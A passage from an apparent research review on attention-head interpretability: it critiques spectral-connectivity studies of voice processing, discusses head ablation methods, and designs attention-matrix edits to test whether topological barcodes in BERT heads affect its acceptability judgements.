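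Noël (2025), in *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers*, averaged the symmetrised attention of all heads in a layer and compared active sentences with their passive versions in 20 languages. Disabling groups of early heads changed the connectivity, but Noël did not measure the effect on the models' output. The evidence linking connectivity to behaviour is correlational. In languages where connectivity fell more, prediction error on passive sentences rose more, with correlations of −.976 for Phi-3-Mini, −.627 for Qwen2.5-7B and −.143 for LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Phi-3-Mini, connectivity changed by −.446 in English, −.134 in French and about .02 or less in every other language, so one or two languages could account for nearly all of that model's correlation.

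Noël (2026), in *Spectral Archaeology*, went further and did measure output. In layer 2 of Phi-3-mini, connectivity falls from about .90 for active English sentences to .14 for passive ones. Noël took the average difference between the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of sentence and added it to the vectors at layer 2, to make passive sentences look more like active ones:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Lost connectivity recovered |
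| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 38.41 | 34.75 | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 113.02 | 90.93 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3B | 130.98 | 95.93 | 1.3% |

Perplexity improved most in the models whose connectivity recovered least. Noël's explanation is that the vector repairs a broken connection in Phi-3-mini and strengthens intact ones in the other models, which had lost almost no connectivity. That's possible, but the added vector lowered perplexity in Mistral and Llama without restoring connectivity, so any improvement in Phi-3-mini may not have come from restored connectivity either. The experiment changes the token vectors directly, so it could also affect the output by routes other than attention.

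### Designing a test for barcodes

Ablation would be the easiest test to start with. Researchers would rank the heads with a topological classifier on half of the sentences, replace each top head's output with its average over many sentences, and measure how BERT's log-odds of "acceptable" change on the other half. Using an average is safer than setting the output to zero because, as Huang notes, zeroed outputs never occurred in the model's training.

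A common coding error when disabling heads is to disable a slice of the layer's output after the heads have been mixed. In Huang's experiments on GPT-2, the effects measured with this error were nearly unrelated to those of the correct method (r = .057), and the five most important heads were entirely different. Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, because accuracy couldn't fall on an arithmetic task where GPT-2 already scored 0%, and could miss a loss of confidence on a copying task where it scored 99.5%. On new copying examples, disabling one of the five selected heads lowered this log-probability by .412 on average, compared with .029 for random heads and .051 for other heads in the same layers. But Huang could not establish that the effect was specific to copying (p = .078, and p = .274 in a larger repeat).

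Ablation also can't isolate topology, because it removes a head's entire output. The heads that TOHA selects are often copying heads, so disabling them would probably produce more unsupported answers even if their topology were irrelevant.

To test the shape itself, one has to edit the attention matrix and leave the value vectors alone. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) did a cruder version of this by replacing heads' attention with uniform or average patterns. For a barcode, the edit has to be more selective. Take six tokens that each put .6 of their attention on one other token, .2 on themselves and .05 on each of the remaining four. The strong links can form different patterns:

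| | Two rings | One ring | One of the two rings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong links | A→B→C→A, D→E→F→D | A→B→C→D→E→F→A | A→C→B→A, D→E→F→D |
| Rows that differ from two rings | – | 2 | 3 |
| H0 bars (maximum) | four of .4, one of .95 | five of .4 | four of .4, one of .95 |
| H1 bar, triangles filled | none | .4 to .95 | none |
| Average row entropy | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Average largest weight | .6 | .6 | .6 |
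| Average self-attention | .2 | .2 | .2 |
| Average asymmetry | .18 | .18 | .18 |

Every token also receives the same total attention in all three patterns, so sink scores can't distinguish them either. Joining the two rings changes only the strong links of C and F, but it changes both the H0 and H1 barcodes. Reversing a ring alters more of the matrix but doesn't change the barcodes. This reversal is an example of the circulation that AlMarri proved H0 can't detect, and it makes a good control.

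For each sentence, researchers would run BERT up to the chosen head, insert the edited matrix, multiply it by the original value vectors and let the rest of the network run normally. A logistic regression trained on H0S predicts the direction of the effect. If its weight for that head is negative, lowering H0S should raise BERT's log-odds of "acceptable". If joining clusters has this effect and the control edits don't, connectivity plays a part in the computation. If both kinds of edit change the output about equally, the output probably depends on which tokens exchange information, which the barcode doesn't record. If neither has an effect, the barcode may be a by-product, or other heads may be compensating. Compensation is plausible because Perez and Reinauer's classifier did well without its best heads, so the experiment should also edit several heads at once.

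Real attention matrices are less regular, so a program would have to search for small edits that change H0S by a set amount while keeping the simple statistics nearly constant. In the last layer, the edits would have to include the classification token's row, because only that row can affect the output.

In some heads, no such edit exists because a single sink receives so much attention that H0S depends only on the sink's strength and the length of the text. The heads that Perez and Reinauer ranked highest may be close to this case, with the separator as the sink.
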